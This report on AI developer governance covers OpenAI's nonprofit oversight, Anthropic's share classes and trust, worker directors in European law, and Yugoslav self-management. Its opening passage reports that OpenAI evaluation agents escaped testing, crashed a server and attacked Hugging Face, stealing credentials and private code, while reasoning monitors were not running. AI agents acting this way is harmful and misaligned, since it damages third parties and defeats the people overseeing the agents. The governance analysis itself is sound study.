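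- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that the company did not have to stop it.
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7.
- About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its production servers, stole credentials and copied private code.
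- OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

OpenAI has admitted that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

Nothing public shows whether the committee knew about the earlier failures or took part in these decisions. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The power to stop a release would not have helped, because the models did their damage during testing. The important decisions were whether to continue on June 27 and whether to restart on July 7, and a committee of part-time directors cannot review every choice of that kind. It could set rules in advance, such as requiring its approval before anyone restarts an evaluation that agents have escaped from. But somebody would have to check that engineers followed the rules,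 and the critics found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff for this work. The agreements require the PBC to supply the people the Foundation reasonably needs.

The Foundation's leaders may not see oversight as its main job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain criticizes this as a worrying departure from the agreements. That may be a little harsh, since Taylor had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, which is different from supervising the company.

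In August, after the attack, OpenAI paused some training and testing because its new model, Astra, was approaching a level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. It resumed its largest training run on August 28. Its safety rules, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, did not yet specify safeguards for models at that level, so the company was devising them as it went. Insisting on the pause would count strongly in the committee's favor, but the critics' account does not connect the committee with the decision.

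### The attorneys general as enforcers

In an ordinary PBC, only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, but OpenAI also has to answer to two state attorneys general. A charity has no stockholders to hold it to its purpose, so American states generally leave that to the attorney general. Under the agreements, OpenAI's leaders must meet with the attorneys general regularly, and the Foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, or weaker rights for its Class N shares. An attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

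Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. Of the 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI compliant with five and presumes that it complies with another eight, mostly because nobody has reported otherwise. It considers three potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the promise to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the promise that most of the PBC's directors will be independent. The attorneys general may know much more, but nothing about their meetings with OpenAI is public. The agreements also require an annual public report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. The critics asked OpenAI to explain in that report when the committee had exercised its powers and what the committee had known before the attack.

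Some commitments are much easier to enforce than others. An attorney general can check whether OpenAI has named a second independent director by a certain date, but would find it far harder to prove that directors considered money when they approved a release, unless the directors put it in writing. The attorneys general also answer to the voters of their own states, and one of the 20 commitments says that the nonprofit holds its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians. People in other countries and people not yet born depend on officials elected in California or Delaware to protect their interests too.

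### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and gave their own company a different governance structure. Anthropic said it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly because the public benefit corporation form does not make directors directly accountable to the public.

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. The preliminary prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock.

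| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
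| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

Anthropic's Class N has nothing in common with OpenAI's except the letter.

Press accounts of who controls Anthropic differ partly because they describe different votes. The general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Trust elects the other four, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, reported that nobody could outvote the seven co-founders, which is true of the general vote.

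### Who the trustees are and what they can do

The Trust has five positions. Existing trustees fill them by majority vote, after giving notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Neither stockholders nor members of the public take part in choosing them. Anthropic chose the first trustees, so every later appointment traces back to the company.

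Advance notice of a proposed trustee goes to people close to management. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She can therefore learn of a proposed trustee in advance, though the right to notice does not include a veto.

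Four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists them as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The prospectus says the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but none of these four made a career in it. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that economic disruption and foreign policy seemed well represented, while the risk of losing control of AI did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

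They may be right, but the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. The trustees could also take advice from safety researchers. The gap would matter most if safety researchers outside the company disagreed with those inside it about a model, because the trustees would then have to decide whom to believe.

The trustees must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust's share has no claim on the company's profits. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust loses nothing when a delay lowers the share price. But the Trust's purpose is to help Anthropic balance its goals as a PBC, which include returns for stockholders. The directors it elects have the same duty to balance those goals as the other directors. A Trust-elected director considering the early release is therefore allowed to count the extra $20 million, while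 an OpenAI director is not.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. Its four directors could if they voted together, and the Trust could replace any who refused. The Trust also advises Anthropic's board and leadership, who can ignore the advice. Zinner adds that filling one of the four seats requires an additional approval. If the founders or the rest of the board could withhold that approval, the trustees could freely fill only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority.

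The Trust's designers published their plan in October 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board until April 14, 2026. Five weeks later, one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down. By Kingston's count, this left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Since a tied vote fails, three directors could block a proposal but not pass one. One of the seven seats was still empty in late September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). If the seat was the Trust's to fill, the trustees had gone four months without using their main power, which is to elect directors.

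Even a united majority would find it expensive to stop work for long. Anthropic has about $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could afford a pause of several months. During a pause of several years, it would be paying for vast numbers of computers it might not be using. Contracts with suppliers such as Google and Broadcom, whose shares carry no general vote, also govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing. Zinner notes that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

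### The founders' share

Founder LLC holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of Anthropic's general vote. Each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct it, although some decisions need a larger majority. If the co-founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore has much less personal control than Zuckerberg has at Meta.

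The founders keep 50.1 percent of the general vote even if Anthropic issues more shares or they sell or give away their own. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares in September, or roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledges, they could own about 2 percent of the shares and still hold more than half of the general vote.

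Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. The argument has some force, because a fund that buys the shares for a year has little reason to accept a costly delay, while the founders have at least said publicly that they would accept one. But if the founders change their minds, no one can remove them from the LLC merely by holding more shares.

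Founders with voting control can also override shareholders who speak up for outsiders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta for years resisted activist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. An Anthropic shareholder with a similar complaint could not outvote the founders, but the Trust's directors might take it up, an option Meta's structure did not offer.

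Anthropic's governance did not seem to deter investors much. The company raised more than $100 billion, and its shares closed above their offer price on November 20. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These results are some evidence that a public seat need not drive investors away, but the evidence is weak because few dual-class companies have anything like the Trust, and buyers may have expected Anthropic to grow so fast that its governance hardly mattered.

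The founders' power ends if fewer than three eligible co-founders remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, the company buys back the Class F share for nothing, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A holders would then decide general votes and elect the three directors outside the Trust's control. The Trust would keep its own seats, if it still existed.

The board would also become staggered, with directors divided into three groups serving three-year terms. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares could not replace all three stockholder-elected directors at one annual meeting, and directors chosen by the Trust would still hold a majority. The founders' departure should therefore make the Trust more powerful, but this is reassuring only if the trustees are still independent and competent by then.

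### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic has also placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, in a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, but they carry no general vote, so the fund gives nobody additional say in when the company releases a model.

Whether the fund represents the public at all depends on who chooses its recipients. If Anthropic's executives choose them, the fund is corporate philanthropy on a very large scale, and the executives could favour causes that also help the company. If the trustees choose them, the same few people will both supervise Anthropic and spend money that grows with its share price. That would give them some of the same mixed motives as the OpenAI Foundation's directors, even without a personal stake.

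### Who can change or abolish the Trust

The Trust's powers would be worth little if the people it is meant to restrain could abolish it. Before the stock market listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or end the Trust, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

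Anthropic's charter before the listing included ways to change the Trust. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that checks some of its entries with an AI model, describes two. One depended on 75 percent of the voting common stock held by founders, and the other on 85 percent of the voting power. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter, with new classes of shares for founders and employees, so the old percentages may no longer apply.

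Mowshowitz reads the new terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. This fits an earlier Business Standard report that the employees' Class E shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Libnanews's description of the final prospectus mentions separate conditions for amending the Trust's share but does not list them. Founders and employees acting together can therefore probably change the Trust, but the exact majority required is uncertain.

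If four founders and just over half of the employees' votes were enough to end the Trust, they could do so during a dispute over a release, but if the change needed 85 percent of the employees' votes, a worried minority of the staff could block it. KSL reports that, according to the filing, the provisions for a future without the Trust's share preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, though outsiders could not enforce them.

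If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a release they thought unsafe, the founders could not reverse the decision through the general vote, which elects only three directors. But Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. They might also be able to vote with the founders to change the Trust, which would be less risky than resigning. Employees who agreed with the dismissal could keep the Trust in place by refusing to vote with the founders.

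## Seats elected by workers

OpenAI's employees pressured its board into reinstating Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Codetermination laws in many European countries give employees a more orderly way to influence a company by letting them elect some of its directors. Staff at an AI developer often learn that a model is dangerous before anyone else does, so directors they elect might warn the rest of the board or vote to delay the model's release. But those directors might also put their own jobs and shares first.

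### The German rules

Large German companies have two boards. An executive board runs the business, while a supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives, and decides major questions such as large investments. Under the main rules, workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where the shareholders' side keeps a tie-breaking vote (Jäger and Schoefer 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). Coal and steel companies have a different arrangement, with a neutral member.

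Shareholder representatives who vote together therefore always win, but the workers need to persuade fewer of them when they hold a larger share of the seats. They need two on a board of nine with three worker directors, but only one on a board of twenty with ten. If the shareholder representatives disagreed about whether to delay a risky release, the workers could decide the matter.

The non-managerial staff elect their directors by secret ballot, and most or all of those elected must be employees of the company. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) notes that worker directors have the same status as other directors and owe their duty to the corporation. A German worker director therefore faces much the same difficulty as an investor's nominee in Delaware. Neither may simply do what whoever chose them wants.

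The 1976 Codetermination Act exempts companies with charitable, educational or scientific aims, among others (text on worker-participation.eu, 2024). A nonprofit like the OpenAI Foundation might well qualify. A business that sells access to its models would have a weaker case, even if its stated mission is scientific.

Thresholds in other countries range from 25 employees in Sweden to 1,000 in Luxembourg and France, according to worker-participation.eu's *Board-level employee representation*. A French company also qualifies if it has 5,000 employees worldwide. French companies need only one or two employee directors, depending on the size of the board, so French workers usually have far less voting power than German ones.

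### What happened when Germany changed the law

Companies with worker directors tend to be larger and older than those without, so a direct comparison of the two groups is weak evidence of the directors' effects. A 1994 change in German law allows a much better comparison.

Until August 1994, nearly every German stock corporation had to give workers a third of its supervisory board, even if it had only a few dozen employees. The government wanted to abolish this rule for corporations with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. At the last minute, they agreed to abolish it only for such corporations founded on or after August 10, 1994. Older ones had to keep their worker directors, so two similar companies founded a few months apart could have different boards for decades.

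Jäger and colleagues compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. To check that companies' ages did not explain the results, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. They also confirmed that the law affected who sat on boards in practice. Among small listed corporations, workers held 29.9 percent of board seats in those founded before 1994 and 3.0 percent in those founded afterward.

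The study tested an old prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that codetermination would let workers consume a company's assets and scare off investors. Economists call the underlying problem hold-up. For example, a company might consider spending $100 million on a factory that would earn $120 million after ordinary wages. Once the factory exists, the company could sell it for only $60 million, so keeping it running would be worth $60 million more than selling it. If workers were strong enough to take half of that extra value, the owners would get back only $90 million of the $100 million they spent. The owners will therefore build the factory only if they expect workers to take less than a third of the extra value.

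The data did not bear this out:

- **Wages.** The estimated effect on a company's pay, after allowing for differences between workers, was between 0.4 and 2.3 percent. The most precise comparisons rule out an increase of more than about 4 percent.
- **Workers' share of gains.** Where value added per worker was 10 percent higher, wages were a little under 1 percent higher, whether or not the company had worker directors.
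- **Investment.** Companies with worker directors had more buildings, equipment, patents and other fixed assets per worker. The estimates imply a difference of 56 to 80 percent, but they are too imprecise for anyone to take the size seriously. They do count against the predicted fall.
- **Profits.** Profitability did not measurably change. Most of the companies did not trade on a stock market, however, and the study had no data on dividends or the companies' market value.

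Companies also did not rush to avoid the rule. If worker directors did serious damage, one would expect owners to have waited until after the cutoff to found their companies, although the late compromise gave them little time to do so. About half of the companies in each group were still operating after 20 years.

These results mostly concern small companies in which workers had a third of the seats or none. Fewer than 7 percent of the newer corporations had 500 or more employees. The results are little evidence about boards on which workers hold half the seats, or about a company with thousands of staff and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Jäger and colleagues left out scientific research firms because the law exempts them, so the sample excludes some of the companies that most resemble an AI laboratory.

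### Voice without much power in Finland and France

Finland introduced a weaker form of codetermination in 1991. Employees of companies with at least 150 staff gained a right to representation, but each company could negotiate its form, which was usually an advisory council. If the two sides could not agree, workers could claim 20 percent of the seats on the board or another senior body of the company's choice. Their representatives had no part in choosing or dismissing managers, or in setting wages.

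In *Voice at Work* (2024), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies just above and below the 150-employee threshold, before and after the law. Labour productivity rose by about 7 percent in the companies that had to offer representation. A worker's yearly chance of losing a job and ending up without work fell by about two percentage points, or 14 percent, while the rate of moves to other jobs hardly changed. Profit margins stayed the same. Finland was in a severe recession, so the effect on layoffs might be smaller in better times.

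The companies may have done better because workers told managers things the managers did not know, and managers explained bad news before laying people off. This is perhaps the most encouraging result in the literature for an AI developer, because even an advisory council with no power to stop a release could tell the board that engineers think a test is inadequate. The board would still decide whether to act on it.

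French unions and employers are more hostile to each other than those in Germany or Finland, which makes France a useful test of whether codetermination needs a cooperative workforce. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) studied a 2015 law that extended workers' board representation to companies with at least 1,000 employees. Fewer workers left or lost their jobs, and companies used fewer fixed-term contracts. Wages generally did not change significantly, and the companies performed no worse.

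The effects may be small because worker directors have little power. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that French employee directors had limited access to board committees, which do much of a board's detailed work. At OpenAI, a worker director outside the Safety and Security Committee might hear about a release only after the committee had approved it.

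Jäger and Schoefer add that many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and that unions and labour law may already deal with problems that worker directors would otherwise solve. American companies have less of both, so worker directors could have larger effects there, whether good or bad.

### What these studies do not measure

The studies of worker directors measure wages, investment, productivity and job security. They weaken the argument that giving seats to people other than shareholders will ruin a business, but they do not measure whether worker directors reduced pollution, made products safer or otherwise protected people outside the company.

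Some effects that benefit a company could even harm outsiders. If worker directors encourage an AI developer to invest more, it may buy more computers and train more powerful models sooner. If they improve productivity, its engineers may finish those models faster. Both effects could reasonably be counted as benefits in a study of a car-parts maker, but someone worried about the speed of AI development might not welcome them at an AI developer.

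The nearest thing to evidence about outsiders comes from a French study of executives' pay. Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux (2025), in *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability*, found that companies with employee directors were more likely to tie executives' pay to social responsibility goals, especially when those directors sat on the pay committee. These arrangements improved the companies' measured performance on social responsibility. So worker directors seem able to influence how a company treats issues beyond wages. But these measures can include the treatment of employees, and a company can improve its score without giving up much profit. Persuading a company to postpone a valuable model for six months would be a harder test of worker directors' influence.

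German worker directors often say that they think further ahead than shareholders. Berthold Huber, who represented workers on the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens, said they focused on safeguarding the company for the long term through investment and innovation. His claim is consistent with the German investment figures. But he was talking about the long-term interests of Siemens, which may differ from those of the public. For example, workers at a coal mine can want it to stay open for another 40 years even if closing it sooner would be better for the public.

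### Whether AI employees would speak for the public

Employees of AI developers are in some ways more promising representatives of the public than most German factory workers, and in other ways less. They know far more about the danger. About two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' messages. They missed the significance, but an outside director would not have known about the messages. A worker director whose colleagues felt free to report such things could ask the executives about them at the next board meeting.

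Many of these employees also joined because they care about what AI does to the world. Some have said so publicly, as in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". But the letter shows only its signers' views, and a worker director has to win an election among the whole staff, including salespeople, recruiters and engineers who think the company is already too cautious. The letter is therefore better evidence that some staff would represent the public well than that the staff would elect them.

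The 2023 letter at OpenAI suggests that a majority of employees might side with the chief executive. If employees had been electing a third of the directors then, those directors would very probably have voted to keep Altman. The staff may have been right, but they were not acting as a check on him.

Owning shares gives employees another reason to side with the company. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. An employee with 20,000 Anthropic shares would have had $1.66 million at the November 2026 offer price of $83. If delaying a model reduced the share price by 5 percent, she would lose $83,000. She might accept that loss to avoid a disaster, but probably not for every precaution a cautious outsider would want.

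Ordinary workers' interests often conflict with those of shareholders, which is one reason to give workers their own directors. At an AI developer, however, a director elected by workers may be another shareholder, with unusually undiversified savings. A pension fund with shares in a thousand companies would suffer if AI damaged the economy, while an employee's savings might depend mostly on one developer beating its competitors. She has more reason than the pension fund to fear an accident that bankrupts the developer, but that fear weakens once she can sell her shares and find another job. This difficulty is related to the horizon problem in worker-run firms.

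A company could reduce this conflict by barring worker directors from owning its shares, or by making them sell gradually on a fixed schedule before and during their term. Either rule would reduce the director's own financial stake, but the colleagues who vote in the next election would still own shares.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who disagree with their company also have to worry about keeping their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Business Standard's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026) reports that the two sides give very different reasons for the firings.

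OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say which information they had mishandled.

The researchers described their dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had been careful to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

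Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, particularly those that would help someone steal a model or attack a server. But the researchers fear that the episode has already discouraged their colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues who are unsure what is allowed will tend to avoid even permitted disagreement.

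A board seat would solve part of this problem. A worker director would be entitled to see confidential papers and discuss them with the other directors, and staff could bring the director their concerns without sending documents outside the company. But the director would still have to keep the board's secrets, so could not tell the public that the majority had ignored a warning.

Worker directors would also need protection from the executives. If only employees can hold the seat, the company can remove an elected director by firing them. Even a bad performance review or a smaller grant of shares might be enough to make a director more compliant. A charter could forbid the company to dismiss a worker director during the term, and for some years afterward, without an outside arbitrator's consent. Staff could also elect a former employee or an independent safety expert, who would be less exposed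 to pressure but would hear less of what goes on inside the company.

### Workers who would have no vote

Ordinary codetermination gives votes to a company's own employees. This leaves out most of the workers whom an AI developer affects.

Developers rely on people who label training data, rate models' answers and remove disturbing material. Many of these people work for contractors, sometimes in other countries, and would have no vote at the developer even if they worked full-time on its models. They may know about problems that its engineers never see, such as which harmful requests users make most often. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) mentions that content moderators have formed a global union alliance to oppose exploitative conditions. A developer could include such workers by giving a vote to anyone who had worked on its models for,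 say, six months of the past year, whoever paid their wages. These workers might well outnumber the salaried staff, and the two groups' interests might conflict, since higher pay for contract workers would come out of the same profits.

People elsewhere who lose their jobs to AI would have no vote at the developer either, and its staff have little reason to vote on their behalf. The developer's engineers want customers for the new model, while the call-centre workers in the earlier example want it released later or not at all.

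Codetermination at the call centre might help these workers more. Their employer decides whether to replace them, and the Finnish and French studies found that representation made jobs more secure. Worker directors could ask for retraining, or for the company to reduce its staff through retirements rather than dismissals. But they could not do much if a competitor used the same model to halve its prices. The workers most exposed to AI also tend to be the least organised. The Roosevelt Institute cites research from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, showing that legal services, finance and office administration are among the most exposed sectors and the least unionised.

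### What reformers and unions want

The most developed proposal for giving AI developers' staff more power is *Shared Code*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public participation in technology. *Shared Code* suggests that worker-run committees at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could take part in decisions usually left to management. The committees would include support and testing staff as well as elite engineers. It also points to German codetermination as a model and claims it has been a great success, but the evidence shows modest benefits and little harm.

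Another of its models is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021. If every other share carried one vote, employees could control the company with just over 9 percent of the shares. This gives staff much more power than a minority of board seats would, but it ties that power to wealth. An engineer with 100,000 shares would have a hundred times as many votes as a laboratory assistant with 1,000, and both would have reason to protect the share price. Anthropic's Class E shares give employees no extra claim on profits, but they carry votes only on limited matters.

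The Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees may lack the information they need and cannot necessarily be relied on to serve the public, particularly when a few elite employees stand to make a great deal of money. It therefore also proposes a council of experts and ordinary people, with rotating membership, which could hold a seat on the company's board and whose decisions might or might not be binding. Staff and the public would then each have their own representatives, so worker directors would not have to choose between the two.

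Adding worker seats to an existing board could weaken a body that already elects directors on the public's behalf. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors. If the company added two directors elected by employees, the Trust would elect four of nine and lose its majority. The two new directors could then form a majority with either the Trust's four directors or the three elected by stockholders. A company could avoid this by giving workers some of the seats that stockholders now fill, but stockholders would have to agree.

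American unions are mostly asking for legal protections rather than seats on developers' boards. In a letter published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO union federation, the Communications Workers of America, the Service Employees International Union and others ask for federal protections for workers against harmful uses of AI that would leave states free to go further, but they do not ask for board seats.

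The union campaigns in the Roosevelt Institute's survey have similar priorities. National Nurses United wants hospitals to keep unproven AI away from patients. The NewsGuild wants human oversight of published journalism and no layoffs caused by AI. The Communications Workers of America wants workers to have a voice in how companies develop and use AI tools. This comes closer to a role in governance, but the union pursues it through collective bargaining. Hollywood writers went on strike for five months in 2023 and won a contract that lets them decide whether to use AI in their own writing. The National Domestic Workers Alliance has gone further and built its own AI tool, which councils of workers help govern.

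These unions mostly represent people who work with AI or might lose work to it, and few of their members could vote in an election at OpenAI. A contract also gives them terms they can enforce, while a minority director can only argue and vote. Some German unions had a related worry after the war, when they opposed the one-third rule as too favourable to owners.

In the United States, calls for worker seats have come more from politicians. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018, would have let employees elect 40 percent of the directors of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Reward Work Act would have let them elect a third of the directors at larger corporations. Either bill would have given AI developers' employees considerably more influence than most European workers have. Contractors who label data for the developers and people who lose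 their jobs to the models would still have had no vote.

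## Self-managed enterprises and the problem of short time horizons

Worker directors in Germany and France share a board with directors chosen by shareholders, whereas Yugoslavia did away with shareholders altogether. For about four decades from 1950, workers in its socialist firms elected the bodies that ran them, but they did not own the firms and took nothing with them when they left. The French Sénat's *Rapport d'information*, written in the early 1970s after a mission to the country, called Yugoslavia the only country to have made self-management the basis of its social system. Its history shows what can happen when people control valuable assets only for as long as they stay.

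### The council, the director and property without an owner

Yugoslavia's first self-management law dates from June 26, 1950. According to the excerpts in the Federal Assembly's *Self-Management in Yugoslavia* (1950), factories remained national property, and workers were to manage them on the community's behalf within the state's economic plan. Everyone employed at a firm could vote by secret ballot for a workers' council, which served for one year. The council approved the firm's plans and accounts and decided how to use whatever surplus the state left it. It also elected a management board of three to eleven people, on which the director sat automatically.

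The law was meant to stop board members from becoming a managerial class. At least three-quarters of the board had to be production workers, who kept their ordinary jobs and received no pay for serving. No more than a third of one year's board could return the next year. The firm could not end a board member's contract during the term, a protection that a worker director at an AI developer would need too. But with this much rotation, most of the people who approved a ten-year investment would have left the board within a year.

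A state body, or the association of firms to which the enterprise belonged, appointed the director, and the workers could only recommend his removal. If the director thought a board decision broke the law or the plan, he could suspend it until his superiors ruled on it, which they had to do within ten days. So in 1950 the firm had someone whose job was to represent society, if one accepts that a one-party state speaks for society.

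In the following decades, the state gave firms more freedom and workers a larger say in choosing the director. The Federal People's Assembly's *Constitution of the Socialist Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (1963) made factories and other means of production "social property", which nobody could own, whether the state, the firm or its workers. The workers could use this property and divide the income, but they had to preserve its value.

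Workers in a self-managed firm must set aside enough to replace equipment as it wears out before they pay themselves, a rule economists call the capital maintenance requirement. If a $100,000 machine loses a tenth of its original value every year, they must set aside $10,000 a year. The rule protects later workers from being left with scrap, much as a rule against spending an endowment protects a charity's later beneficiaries.

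The arrangement lasted until a 1988 law on enterprises opened the way to private and mixed ownership, shortly before Yugoslavia itself broke up.

### Who looked after society's interest

A factory without an owner still needs someone to object when its workers run it down. In Yugoslavia, several bodies had that job.

The commune, the unit of local government, took part with the workers in selecting directors. The 1963 constitution also allowed representatives of the wider community to join in managing a firm on matters of special concern to it. This came close to a public seat, though only for those matters. But the commune's interests differed from society's. The constitution gave local communities revenue from personal incomes, so a commune could gain when a firm raised pay instead of buying equipment. A commune would also have good reason to keep a local factory open at the rest of the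 country's expense.

The Communist Party, renamed the League of Communists, could in principle take a wider view, because it operated everywhere. The constitution gave it the leading role in protecting the socialist system. But people who disagreed with the party about what society needed in the long run could not vote it out.

Assemblies at the various levels of government had the most drastic powers. Under the Federal Assembly's *Constitution of Yugoslavia (1974)*, if a firm had seriously harmed social interests, an assembly could dissolve its workers' council, dismiss its managers and appoint temporary ones. An assembly could also suspend a decision that damaged social property, but it then had to take the matter to court.

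The same constitution created the social attorney of self-management, an official charged with protecting both workers' rights and social property. Ivković and Petrović (2024), in *Social Advocate of Self-Government According to the Constitution of the SFRJ from 1974*, explain how the office worked. An assembly chose the attorney for a single term of eight years, and could not dismiss the attorney for taking the wrong side in a particular case. Firms had to supply information on request. The attorney could then:

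- warn a firm that a decision was unlawful and propose a correction;
- demand a meeting of its managing body, and convene one if the firm had not done so within 15 days;
- ask a court to suspend a decision, which the court had to rule on within three days;
- ask an assembly to remove the managers or dissolve the workers' council.

The attorney could not cancel a firm's decision. Even without that power, a guardian who can force a meeting and obtain a quick hearing can often stop something irreversible, whereas an ordinary minority director has to persuade colleagues first.

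The attorney's independence was limited, though, because an assembly could end the term early if it found the attorney "morally and politically" unfit. Ivković and Petrović doubt that the ruling party allowed anyone with ideas it could not accept to hold the office. They describe the office's legal powers but not how often it used them or whether firms obeyed, so it is hard to say how much property it saved. In 1991 Yugoslavia's constitutional court struck down parts of the law governing the office, and the 1992 constitution left the office out.

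Algeria relied more heavily on a state-appointed director. Self-management began there spontaneously in 1962, the year of independence, and President Ahmed Ben Bella formalized it by decree in March 1963. On paper, each unit had a general assembly of its workers, a workers' council, a management committee, a president and a director. According to Country Studies' *Algeria Aftermath of the War*, boards elected by the workers directed production, financing and marketing alongside directors chosen by the state. Country Studies judges the system a failure, particularly in farming, and blames this partly on incompetent officials, graft and theft.

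Algeria's experiment provides little evidence about whether workers neglect the future. It ran for only a few years in a country that had just fought a long war, and many of its problems would have hurt any kind of firm. But it is a reason not to assume that a state appointee will protect the public's assets. If the ministry a director answers to is incompetent or dishonest, society may end up worse off than if the workers had managed alone.

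### Why members might turn newcomers away

The first influential economic model of a firm like Yugoslavia's appeared in 1958. Ward, in *The Firm in Illyria*, which a 1977 collection reprinted, took the name from an ancient region of the western Balkans. In his model, members do not try to maximise profit. They maximise income per member:

y = (pQ(L) − R) / L

Here L is the number of members, Q(L) is their output, p is the price of the product and R is a fixed charge, such as factory rent. A new member raises everybody's income only by adding more to the firm's revenue than the current average income, y. The firm stops growing when the revenue added by a new member equals y.

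The model has a strange result. Suppose a firm's output rises with the square root of its membership. With 100 members, it has revenue of $10 million and a fixed charge of $5 million, so each member earns $50,000. The last member also adds $50,000 to revenue, so the firm is at the size that maximizes income per member. If the price of its product then rises by 25 percent, revenue rises to $12.5 million and each member earns $75,000.

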